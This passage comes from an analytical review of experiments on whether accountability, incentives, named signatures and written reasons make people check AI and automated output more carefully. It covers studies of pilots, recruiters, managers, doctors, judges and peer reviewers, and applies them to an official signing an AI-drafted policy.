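Accountability had less effect on professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, studied pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated scenarios in which they could miss problems the automation hadn't flagged or follow its wrong advice. The accountability the researchers imposed had no significant effect on performance. In a second analysis, however, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable had checked the automation more. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects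 of accountability on automation bias*, also describe their results in terms of people who "perceived themselves as accountable".

This correlation is weaker evidence than the failed manipulation, because conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Suppose half of the pilots are conscientious. They check 80% of the automation's output, and 80% of them say they feel accountable. The other half check 40%, and 20% of them say they feel accountable. Pilots who feel accountable will then check 72% on average and the rest 48%, even if feeling accountable has no effect on checking. A pilot who has just double-checked every reading also has good reason to describe himself as accountable. Random assignment would rule out both explanations, but the researchers could not randomly assign the feeling of accountability, only the demand for it.

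The pilots may have ignored the demand because they already answered to an employer, a regulator and their passengers, so answering to a researcher as well added little. An official with twenty years of service may be more like the pilots than like students who have never had to account for a flight. If so, a new rule that makes her answerable for her drafts might barely change how accountable she feels or how she checks them.

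### An unreliable aid and a computer partner

Accountability might help most when the machine is unreliable. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 undergraduates a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers had made accountable.

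Each combination of aid and accountability had only 13 students on average, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. An aid that is wrong four times in ten also gives people plenty of reasons to doubt it. The official's draft, by contrast, is mostly right, and she may read for an hour without finding an error. The experiment doesn't show whether accountability would keep her checking in those conditions.

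Another experiment suggests that accountability can change how people use a machine without improving the overall result. Adam Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, noted that the researcher had been present as an authority figure in earlier experiments. He wanted to know whether accountability would work without one, a situation closer to that of an official working alone.

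Forty students played a 16-minute game in which they ran a hospital alongside one run by a computer agent. Treating a patient required a nurse and either a doctor or a surgeon, and players could give staff to the agent, which reciprocated. Half the students read in their training slides that a subject-matter expert would interview them afterwards and ask them to justify their strategies. Wilkins told the other half that a hard-drive fault had prevented him from collecting any data, and left an unplugged drive beside the computer to make this believable.

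Students who expected the interview gave the agent 13.9 members of staff on average, while the others gave 9.3. So the agent treated more patients (58.0 against 53.2), but the students treated fewer (79.6 against 82.6). The combined total rose by only about two patients, which could easily be chance. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), the published account of the experiment, also reports that accountable participants took longer to make decisions.

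Wilkins interprets the sharing as a sign that accountable students cared more about the whole system. They may also have shared because they guessed that the interviewer, as an expert, was unlikely to praise hoarding surgeons. The experiment can't distinguish this kind of conformity from greater engagement. It also didn't measure whether students caught the machine's mistakes, so it offers no direct evidence about scrutiny.

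Wilkins's experiment also shows how hard it is to measure felt accountability. Wilkins asked the students how prepared they were to justify their decisions to an interviewer, expecting those who had been warned to feel more prepared. The warned students averaged 5.55 on a seven-point scale, slightly below the 5.95 of students who thought that nobody was recording anything. The difference wasn't reliable, and the question may have measured confidence more than accountability, since students who don't expect an interview can easily feel ready for one.

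### Telling recruiters that they are responsible

Kupfer and colleagues tested a measure that employers could easily copy. They asked 93 people, nine in ten of them students, to act as recruiters using an AI dashboard. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants.

The researchers put three mistakes into each set of ratings. Two applicants who lacked an essential qualification scored too high, and one scored too low because the dashboard hadn't recognised an academic title. The first screen showed only the ratings and a few keywords, so participants had to open the applicants' files to find the mistakes.

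All participants read how the dashboard worked. One group also read how AI had produced the scores, that similar systems had made errors, and that they should therefore check all the relevant information. Another group read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment and that they were responsible for the decision. Their instructions ended with a notice that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards, but the researchers never asked any.

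In the table, the first two columns of results come from the first job, and participants' ratings of their own decisions cover both.

| Instructions | Detailed pages opened | Suitable applicants chosen, out of 5 | Own rating of decisions, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.3 | 4.10 | 3.72 |
| With a warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| With responsibility and expected questions | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.16 |

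People who read the warning opened nearly twice as many detailed pages as those with basic instructions. For the second job, they also spent more time on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot. The responsibility group didn't reliably check more than the basic group on any measure, though they were more likely to say that they had checked because they felt responsible (3.50 against 2.64 on a five-point scale).

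The experiment was too small to show that warnings work but responsibility doesn't. The responsibility group opened about two more detailed pages than the basic group, with a margin of error from four fewer to eight more. That range includes the warning's effect of about seven extra pages.

Neither group chose reliably better applicants. They had little room to improve, since even people with basic instructions picked more than four of the five suitable applicants. Across all groups, people who spent more time in the files chose better, but this finding has the same weakness as the one about pilots, because careful people may choose better for other reasons.

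Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the responsibility instructions failed because responsibility improves performance when people answer for their process, not for the result. I don't find this convincing, because the participants had read that they would answer questions about their reasoning, which is a form of process accountability. Another of their explanations seems more likely. People in a laboratory expect to be evaluated regardless of the instructions, so the basic group may have felt nearly as accountable as the responsibility group.

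Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, also report that instructions about responsibility had no effect. Their participants, tasks and planted mistakes match those of Kupfer and colleagues so closely that the two papers appear to analyse the same experiment, so this is probably not a separate failure. Malin and colleagues also asked a narrower question. They found that people who looked at all the applicants about equally chose better, and that neither set of extra instructions changed the strength of that relationship.

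Each participant made two selections, 186 in all, and in 31 of these the participant opened no applicant's file. Nobody who did this made a selection without errors, and 13 people opened no files for either job. Those who did open files paid the most attention to the applicants at the top of the AI's ranking. An official may similarly pay more attention to the "key figures" on page one of a draft than to a doubtful estimate on page 31.

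Participants' ratings of their own work also suggest that signatories may not accurately report how carefully they checked. People who had read about errors rated their decisions more highly than the basic group rated theirs, although their choices weren't reliably better. In Skitka's flight simulator study, students with an automated aid reported as much effort as those without one but missed far more of the events that the aid failed to announce.

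### Paying people to be right

An employer can also give people a stake in the result without asking them to explain anything. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked online workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The workers first answered alone, then saw an AI system's prediction and gave a final answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half the time, but didn't tell the workers this.

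The first experiment compared 40 workers on fixed pay with 45 who could lose part of a bonus. Each wrong answer took 80 cents from a possible $2 on eight of the reviews and 10 cents from a possible $1 on the other eight.

When their first answer was wrong, workers with 80 cents at stake switched to correct advice more often than those on fixed pay. They were no better at rejecting wrong advice, and workers with 10 cents at stake were worse at it than those on fixed pay. The claim in the paper's summary that people discounted bad advice more often when the stakes were higher is therefore true only of the comparison between 80 cents and 10 cents.

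Overall accuracy was 48% on fixed pay and 49% with money at stake, slightly worse than a coin toss. In a second experiment, with 76 other workers, the AI also highlighted the words behind its prediction, and the higher stake no longer gave a reliable advantage.

The first version of the paper was subtitled *Performance Pressure Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making*, which overstates these results. The second version, from 2025, describes a more mixed result.

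Most of these workers probably couldn't tell a deceptive review from a genuine one. In the model of the official's afternoon, that would mean k, how quickly they found errors, was close to zero, so raising e, the time they spent, would have helped little. The official has a better chance of finding errors because she can read the finance note.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task more like hers. Their 2,784 participants looked at tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports and checked whether an AI system had extracted the right figures. They could accept each figure or flag it as wrong. The researchers varied three things:

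- whether participants could earn a bonus for high accuracy;
- whether anyone who flagged a figure also had to type in the correct one;
- whether the first three of the ten figures were all right or all wrong.

The published version of *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three figures had a meaningful effect, but that people flagged fewer errors and accepted more wrong figures when they had to type in the correct figure to object. This is discouraging for the usual approval process, in which an official who rejects the £4 million has to find out what the figure should be, while one who accepts it has no further work to do.

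A bonus may fail because it is too small, so the result doesn't rule out that larger stakes would have an effect. In the model, the official reads nothing until the expected loss from signing a draft unread passes a threshold. An online worker who could earn a small bonus may be below a similar threshold, while an official who could lose a promotion may be well above it.

The strongest predictor of performance was participants' attitude to AI and automation. Among those who had answered questions about it a week earlier, sceptics caught more errors than people who were favourable. As with the pilots, the researchers didn't assign these attitudes, so sceptics may differ in other ways. But Kupfer and colleagues assigned their warning at random, and it led people to open more files. Together, the two experiments suggest that a specific reason to doubt the machine may improve checking as much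 as a reason to fear the consequences.

### A reminder, a stake and an interview

Researchers and employers call all of these treatments "accountability", but each gives a signatory a different reason to act. Suppose the department tries each of them on the official.

It could print "You are responsible for the contents of this document" above the signature line. She already knows that, and reading it gives her no reason to think anyone will ask about page 31. None of these experiments clearly tested such a reminder alone, because the recruiters who read about their responsibility also read that they would face questions. The two together produced no clear improvement, so there is little reason to expect much from the reminder alone.

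The department could instead link part of her pay to whether her policies turn out to be accurate. This gives her a reason to be right but doesn't require her to know why. If the drafts are usually sound, she can earn most of the money by signing every one. The experiments with bonuses found mixed effects or none, though they involved small sums and people whose careers weren't at risk.

A signatory who expects an interviewer to ask how she satisfied herself about the £4 million cost has a reason to check it. If she signs without checking, she will have no answer, even if the figure is correct, because she can't explain it for long without knowing where it came from. This is the main theoretical advantage of expecting to explain a figure over being told that one is responsible for it, since she can be responsible for the figure without thinking about it.

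The evidence for this advantage is weaker than the argument for it. Wilkins's students changed their behaviour when they expected an interview, but the recruiters in Kupfer's experiment, who also expected questions, didn't reliably change theirs. The way they were told may have mattered. Wilkins told students that an expert would ask them to justify their strategies, whereas the recruiters' instructions mentioned the questions only after a paragraph about the law and didn't say who would ask them.

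The comparison groups also differed. Wilkins's other students believed that their data would not be passed on to anyone, so his experiment compared an interview with almost no accountability. The official is already accountable, because her name is on the policy, the department keeps the file, and a landlord's lawyer could ask for it next year. An interview would add to that accountability, as the researchers' demands did for the pilots and probably for the recruiters, and those demands made no reliable difference in either case. An experiment that compares an expected interview with anonymity will therefore probably exaggerate what an interview would do for a working signatory.

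No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have led people to expect that they would have to justify approving AI-written text. Recent experiments on reliance have more often varied what the AI shows. The annotated reading list in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) includes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while source citations were associated with less overreliance. Another, with 400 people, tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad.

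An experiment on expected justification would have to be larger than most of those described here. Suppose 40% of officials catch a planted error in the cost when nobody mentions an interview, and 55% catch it when they expect one. Researchers would need about 170 officials in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Wilkins had 20 people in each group, and Kupfer and colleagues had about 30. Comparing a reminder, a bonus and an interview with ordinary signing would take four groups, or about 680 officials, though fewer if each draft contained several planted errors. Every official would have to sign the draft in their own name, so that the comparison is with the accountability they already have at work.

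## When responsibility shifts to the AI, and when agreeing with it is safest

An official who signs a policy in her own name may still feel that someone else is responsible for its mistakes. People who share a task tend to hand part of their responsibility to their co-workers without noticing, and *Check the box!* describes the same tendency when the co-worker is an automatic system. If she accepts the responsibility, she may decide that agreeing with the machine is easiest to defend. Either way, she can check less even though the rules about who signs and who answers for the policy haven't changed.

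### The same draft from a tool and from an "employee"

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether managers check a document differently depending on who supposedly wrote it. They first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Thirty-one per cent said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. When the researchers asked one manager whose fault it is when the AI makes a mistake, the manager replied that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

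About a week after the survey, the managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with built-in errors. The documents were job descriptions for the HR managers and budgets for the finance managers. At random, some managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, some that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had drafted them, and some that a human employee called Alex had. The documents were the same whichever drafter was named.

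The researchers analysed results from 813 managers and scored their accuracy from 0 to 1, rewarding them for finding errors and penalising them for flagging correct material. Managers who thought they had used an AI tool averaged 0.48, and the other two labels each changed this by less than 0.01. Across the whole sample, calling the AI an employee had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes.

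The results differed among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their charts. The table shows this subgroup. Its last column adds the estimated effect of the "AI employee" label to the average for the "AI tool" label.

| Managers in companies with AI agents on their charts | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for another reviewer when asking could cost them | 50% | 72% |
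| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

Managers who asked for another reviewer gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more. In the comparison group, 45% wanted another reviewer on these terms, compared with 98% when the researchers had asked with no tickets at stake. A department that lets officials pass drafts to a colleague without penalty should therefore expect them to pass on nearly everything, whether or not they have read it.

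The additional requests in the subgroup weren't necessarily a mistake. Managers with the "AI employee" label more often asked for help when they had done badly, or declined it when they had done well. This doesn't show that they knew how badly they had checked, because most managers caught fewer than half of the errors, and almost anyone who asked more often would have scored better on this measure.

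### What the subgroup can support

The subgroup had about 190 managers, or roughly 60 for each label, if companies with AI agents on their organization charts were as common in the experiment as in the survey. The label's effect on accuracy differed between these companies and the others at the 5% significance level, and its effect on requests for review differed at the 1% level. The shift in responsibility, which would explain the other two results, reached only the 10% level, so it is the least certain of the three.

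Another of the researchers' comparisons raises doubts about that explanation. In companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, the "AI employee" label moved about 6 points of responsibility away from the manager and a similar amount to the AI, but accuracy didn't fall. People can apparently assign themselves less responsibility for a document and still check it just as well.

The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Managers in the "AI tool" group read that they had recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents with it themselves. Those given ALEX-3 read that it had been their direct report for six months. They may have checked its work less because it sounded more experienced, or because they hadn't produced the draft themselves. An official could face the same difference, depending on whether she prompts the system herself or receives its drafts from another team.

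Some accounts of the experiment have made the subgroup result sound general. Krass begins *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for an MIT research initiative, by reporting that treating AI agents as employees lowers the quality of review and erodes professional identity and trust, and mentions later that the groups hardly differed overall. The findings about identity and trust are correlations from the survey. In the experiment, the label had no reliable effect on managers' worries about their jobs.

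BCG's summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, mentions a study of more than 1,200 managers and reports that managers caught 18% fewer errors when AI was presented as an employee. The paper itself reports a 16% fall in the accuracy score, and only in a subgroup comparison of perhaps 120 people.

The experiment gives departments that already treat their AI system as a colleague some reason to stop. In other departments, there is little reason to think, based on this experiment, that giving the system a name and a job title would change how carefully people check its work.

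### When the AI explains itself

Giving reasons for a figure can also make an AI system seem responsible for it. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time.

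People who found the AI's reasoning clearer also thought it more competent and assigned it more responsibility for the outcome. People who held either belief more strongly tended to give up more correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. On average, each participant did this about once. Among people with similar beliefs about the AI's competence and responsibility, however, those who found its reasoning clearer adopted fewer wrong answers.

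The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, not what people believed about the AI. The correlation between seeing explanations and assigning responsibility to the AI was 0.10, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. Participants answered the questions about responsibility after they had finished with the cars, including one on whether the outcome was the AI's "responsibility (contribution)". Someone who had just taken its advice on several cars could truthfully answer yes. Deferring to the AI may therefore have made people see it as responsible, rather than the reverse.

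If the effect is real, it would matter for a draft that includes a fluent paragraph justifying its £4 million estimate. The official might feel that someone has already answered for the figure and move on without checking it.

### What onlookers think of the person in charge

People outside the department may not share the official's view of who is responsible. *Who Is to Blame?* cites research suggesting that people tend to explain their own actions by their circumstances and other people's actions by something about the person. It also cites evidence that users hold a software agent more responsible when it seems more autonomous. An official whose AI system works from a two-page brief with little help might therefore feel less responsible for the draft than one who guides the system page by page.

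Onlookers seem to blame supervisors less when a machine works entirely on its own. In *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants considered the supervisor of a fully autonomous AI system or robot less responsible, and less deserving of punishment, than the supervisor of a supervised one. But a signatory can't expect much of this leniency, because her role is to supervise. She is more like the driver of a partly automated car. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that observers blame these drivers even for crashes they couldn't reasonably avoid.

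The official may therefore feel less answerable than her critics will later think she is. None of these studies collected both a signatory's and her critics' views on the same document, so the size of the gap is unknown.

### Doctors who overrule the machine

An official who expects to be blamed for mistakes may ask which decision would attract the least blame. The best evidence on this comes from medicine, where researchers have asked people to judge doctors who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice.

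Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the usual dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high. The doctor accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

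In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with Americans in 2023 and extended it to Germany. They included German doctors because courts there appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case. In the table, higher ratings mean less blame.

| AI's advice | Doctor's decision | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | German doctors | German public |
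|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose | Accepts it | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Unusual dose | Accepts it | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose | Gives the usual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Usual dose | Gives an unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

When the AI recommended the usual dose, all four groups judged a doctor who accepted it more favourably than one who didn't. When it recommended an unusual dose, accepting it improved judgements of the doctor slightly in the 2020 group and made little difference in the three later groups. A doctor who cared only about avoiding blame could therefore accept whatever the AI recommended without reading the patient's file.

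The advantage of agreeing with the AI may be shrinking. In 2020, Americans rated a doctor who gave the usual dose 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it than if it hadn't. By 2023 the difference was 0.42, about a third as large. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the pattern stayed the same. Differences between the samples could explain some of the decline. Michael Bernstein, who has run similar experiments on radiologists, says in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that views of AI and human liability are changing quickly.

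Because the patient was always harmed, participants could conclude that any advice the doctor rejected had been right. They may have been punishing doctors for guessing wrong rather than for rejecting the AI's advice. Yet they were fairly lenient towards doctors who had guessed wrong by accepting harmful advice. The experiments didn't vary how carefully the doctor had checked the advice, so they can't show whether checking would have made participants more lenient.

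Tobia and colleagues also take their results as a sign that patients may not object strongly to doctors who follow AI advice. This evidence is indirect, since participants were judging a lawsuit rather than choosing a doctor.

### Radiologists and the AI penalty

Bernstein and his colleagues studied a more common situation, in which a radiologist misses something on a scan. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two hypothetical malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had failed to see bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

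Suppose an AI system flags 100 brain scans for bleeding, a radiologist can see nothing wrong on any of them, and five of the patients do have bleeding. If she overrules the AI every time, she risks five lawsuits that most jurors would decide against her. If she agrees every time, she avoids all five, and the other 95 patients, few of whom are likely to sue, have further tests they didn't need. Agreeing may well be the right policy for something as dangerous as bleeding in the brain, but she could follow it without looking at any of the scans again.

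When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, telling jurors how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein thinks such figures make people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict AI, because they correct the impression that it is always right. But here they helped a radiologist who had agreed with it. Publishing error rates could therefore make it safer for radiologists to disagree with the AI about a scan it has flagged, and also to stop looking at a scan it has cleared.

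A follow-up experiment tested whether a radiologist's procedure affects blame for missing bleeding on a scan. The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* reports 282 participants. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of them blamed a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, and 53% blamed one who had read it twice.

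This suggests that outsiders give signatories some credit for checking, even when they miss the problem. But the jurors had no evidence that the second reading was any more careful than the first. A radiologist could earn the same credit by opening the scan twice and glancing at it, and an official could earn it by initialling every page. AJMC (2026) also points out that we don't know whether a second reading would reduce blame when the AI has missed the problem too.

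### A figure that looks objective

People may also rely on a machine because its figures look impartial to outsiders. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, studied how managers use algorithms when they report to people outside the company. They asked 410 online workers to imagine they owned a house and estimate its value. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell. Others had to report it on a business loan application, and felt slightly more pressure to justify it.

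Participants gave a first estimate, saw a second one from either an algorithm or an estate agent, and then gave a final figure. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it fully. When participants knew nothing about the algorithm's accuracy, they moved 0.53 of the way towards its figure if they were deciding whether to sell, and 0.72 if they were applying for a loan.

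The advice was always 6% below the participant's own first estimate. Someone who began with $300,000 saw $282,000, and someone who began with $400,000 saw $376,000 for the same house. The advice therefore contained no independent information about what the house was worth. Loan applicants moved only 0.58 of the way towards the estate agent's figure, which was just as low. This suggests that they didn't move further towards the AI's figure just because a lower figure looks more honest.

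A second experiment, with 101 people, suggests why they preferred the algorithm. Participants applying for the same kind of loan chose which adviser to use. Of those told to give an objective estimate, 54% chose the algorithm, compared with 37% of those told to give an accurate one. The difference was of borderline statistical significance. Participants overall considered people more prone to bias and algorithms slightly more prone to error, so some may have chosen the algorithm because it was easier to defend, not because they expected it to be right.

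An official reporting to a parliamentary committee could reason in the same way. If she changes the £4 million estimate, someone may accuse her of adjusting it to suit the minister, but if she leaves it alone, she can say the system produced it.

### An audience that distrusts AI

Aghazadeh and colleagues note that in earlier studies of financial reporting and auditing, people generally gave algorithms less weight than human advisers, especially when they faced a high risk of inspection. These results don't necessarily contradict the loan experiment. An auditor who thinks inspectors distrust algorithms has reason to ignore them, just as a loan applicant has reason to follow an algorithm that lenders consider impartial.

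Suppose the official knows that her reviewer thinks AI drafts are worthless. She could satisfy him by rewriting the introduction, replacing a few figures and telling him how much she changed. If the draft correctly puts the cost at £14 million, but last year's policy said £4 million, she might copy in the old figure and make the document worse. If her reviewer trusted the system instead, she would leave the cost alone, whether it was right or wrong. People tend to conform to the views they know their audience holds, and she could satisfy either reviewer without opening the finance note.

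The number of changes she makes and how often she accepts a draft are therefore poor measures of her scrutiny. A department would encourage needless changes if it treated heavy editing as proof of care, and would encourage officials to leave drafts unchanged if it asked them to explain only their changes. A reviewer who questions her about particular figures would need to include some she kept and some she changed. If he asked about only one kind, she could avoid his questions by choosing the other.

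## Named signatures and written reasons in working institutions

Doctors, judges, peer reviewers, auditors and mortgage companies had to sign their work or give reasons for it long before AI wrote any of it. Randomised trials on some of these groups provide evidence of what a signature or a written reason does in an ordinary job.

### Doctors who had to justify an antibiotic

Guidelines advise against antibiotics for colds, flu and acute bronchitis, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. In a trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2016, Meeker and colleagues tested three new arrangements with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. They randomly assigned each practice to none, some or all of the arrangements for 18 months.

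Under the first arrangement, a clinician who prescribed an antibiotic for one of these illnesses had to type a justification, which went into the patient's record. Under the second, the computer suggested other treatments. Under the third, clinicians received a monthly email comparing their rate of inappropriate prescriptions with the best performers' rates.

CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports results from the year after all three stopped. The table shows how often visits for these illnesses led to an antibiotic. The two middle columns differ slightly, probably because the trial and the follow-up used separate analyses.

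| Practices | Start of trial | Month 18 | Start of follow-up year | End of follow-up year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrangement | 24.1% | 13.1% | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Prescribing nearly halved even in practices with no new arrangement, whose clinicians had also volunteered for the trial and been trained on the guidelines. Having to write a justification cut the rate by a further 7 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 3 to 9. Peer comparison cut it by about 5 points, and suggested alternatives by an estimated 5, though chance could explain the result for suggested alternatives.

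The trial is good causal evidence that having to write a reason changes what professionals do. It is less clear that accountability caused the change, because a doctor could avoid typing a justification by not prescribing the drug. A lazy doctor therefore had the same incentive not to prescribe as one who worried about what colleagues would think.

In an approval process, laziness can easily lead the housing official to accept the draft's figures, because she usually has less to do if she leaves them alone, as Beck and colleagues' experiment suggested.

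The doctors also had an easier problem than she does. They already knew from the guidelines which prescriptions were inappropriate, so the trial tested whether they would follow those guidelines, not whether they could find a mistake they didn't know about.

Most of the benefit of written justifications disappeared once the prompts stopped. At the start of the follow-up year, the antibiotic prescribing rate in practices that had used the prompts was 8.1 percentage points lower than in practices with no new arrangement. By the end, the difference was 1.6 points and no longer statistically significant. Practices that had received peer-comparison emails still had a significantly lower rate, by 5.5 points. The researchers suggested that clinicians may have quickly noticed when the prompts vanished, while the emails may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves. A department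 that wants the benefit of written reasons to last should therefore expect to keep asking for them.

Other trials give the written justifications some support. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a smaller pilot of the same three arrangements, found that none of them reliably affected prescribing for these illnesses. But the prescribing rate across the whole pilot fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, which made the effect of any one arrangement hard to detect. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of randomised trials in children's medicine, found that measures that included accountability and feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than communication training or stand-alone software did.

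### Judges who write before they decide

Judges are the professionals people most associate with written reasons, but Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, point out that many judicial decisions come with no detailed reasons or none at all. Judges who write reasons can decide first and explain afterwards. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested the opposite order, with reasons written before the decision, on serving judges in China.

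Some of the judges received information designed to make them dislike the defendant. This information influenced judges who decided immediately significantly more than those who first had to write down their reasons. In a second experiment, making judges wait and deliberate before deciding had a similar effect. The benefit of writing may therefore come from the extra time to think rather than from the writing itself or the expectation that someone will read it.

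A compulsory pause would be easy to copy, but it works better for some mistakes than others. Thinking again can help a judge notice that he dislikes the defendant, but an official will not learn of the £14 million figure in a finance note by thinking for ten minutes without opening it.

Liu's third experiment comes closest to the official's situation. It found that delegating the writing of reasons, as some judges do to law clerks, reinforced judges' biases. One possible explanation is that a judge who delegates receives a competent argument for whatever he already preferred, and misses the chance to discover, by writing the reasons himself, that they are weak. An official who writes a two-page brief and gets back 60 pages has delegated the reasons too. If Liu's result carries over to AI, the draft could make her surer of a preference she had before anyone looked at the evidence.

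Written reasons can also hide what drove a decision. In experiments with Chinese judges, Liu and Li (2019, *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*) found that judges swayed by something they should have ignored may use legal techniques to justify the result. Someone who reads only the finished opinion might see nothing wrong with it. All of these were controlled experiments, so the effects are probably real, but a judge in an experiment doesn't have to face the losing side or an appeal court.

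### Reviewers who sign their reports

Scientific journals ask experts to read a paper and report what is wrong with it, which is close to what the official should do with the draft. The BMJ, a British medical journal, has tested whether its reviewers do this better under their own names.

In the first of two trials, reported in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews*, van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999) invited two reviewers for each of 125 papers. They asked one, chosen at random, to be identified to the paper's authors and kept the other anonymous. Editors rated the reviews from 1 to 5 without knowing which reviewers had agreed to be named. Named reviewers averaged 3.09 and anonymous ones 3.06, and both groups spent about the same time on their reviews. The clearest difference was in the share of people first invited who declined, which was 35% when the authors would learn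 their names and 23% when they wouldn't.

By the time of the second trial, published in 2010, reviewers normally signed the reports that authors received. Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (*Effect on peer review of telling reviewers*) told a random half of the reviewers that their signed reports might also be posted on the journal's website. Those reviewers spent an average of 182 minutes on their reviews, 25 more than the others. Editors rated their reports 3.40, against 3.36 for the rest. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of less than 0.4 wouldn't matter to an editor, and the results ruled out a difference of 0.4 or more.

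This result is disappointing for anyone who wants to improve scrutiny by publishing signatures. The reviewers learned about the wider audience before they began the review, and they couldn't know what all of the website's readers would think. Lerner and Tetlock would expect both conditions to make people more self-critical. The reviewers did spend more time, but they may have spent it wording their criticisms more carefully instead of finding more to criticise. They also had no reason to expect anyone to question them.

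The trial may have missed an effect on less careful reviewers. More than half of the reviewers the journal approached declined before learning which group they would be in, and van Rooyen and colleagues suggest that those who accepted may already have been the careful ones. One hint of improvement came from papers the journal later accepted, where editors rated reports 0.29 points higher if the reviewers expected them to be published. But the papers' authors saw no such difference, and the editors' result came from one of several subgroup comparisons.

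The editors' ratings also can't show whether a reviewer's criticisms were correct. An earlier trial that van Rooyen and colleagues describe used a more direct measure, sending the same paper to many reviewers and counting the weaknesses that 221 of them commented on. These reviewers commented on about two weaknesses each on average, and those who had to sign did no better than those who stayed anonymous.

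Some of the evidence is more positive. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* cites research in which 76% of reviewers agreed to sign. The signed reviews were better and more courteous, and took longer, but they were also more likely to recommend publication. Reviewers who sign know that their audience, the author, wants to hear that the paper is good, so some of the extra courtesy may be conformity. *The academic impact of Open Science* describes a survey of 12 reviewers, most of whom said they were more likely to write "bland and cautious" reviews when they weren't anonymous.

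The rise in refusals could matter as much to a department as any change in quality. If officials can choose whether to sign, a stricter rule may drive away people who know how much they would have to check, leaving the signing to those who worry less. It may equally drive away the careless. In peer review, however, Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues (2019) found no significant fall in willingness to review once five journals began publishing reports. Their paper, *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior*, examined 18,525 reviews and compared the periods before and during the change, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

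### Audit partners who sign by name

A reviewer who misses a mistake seldom faces consequences, but the partner in charge of a company's audit can lose their career over one. British audit reports carried only the firm's name until a new rule required the lead partner to sign personally.

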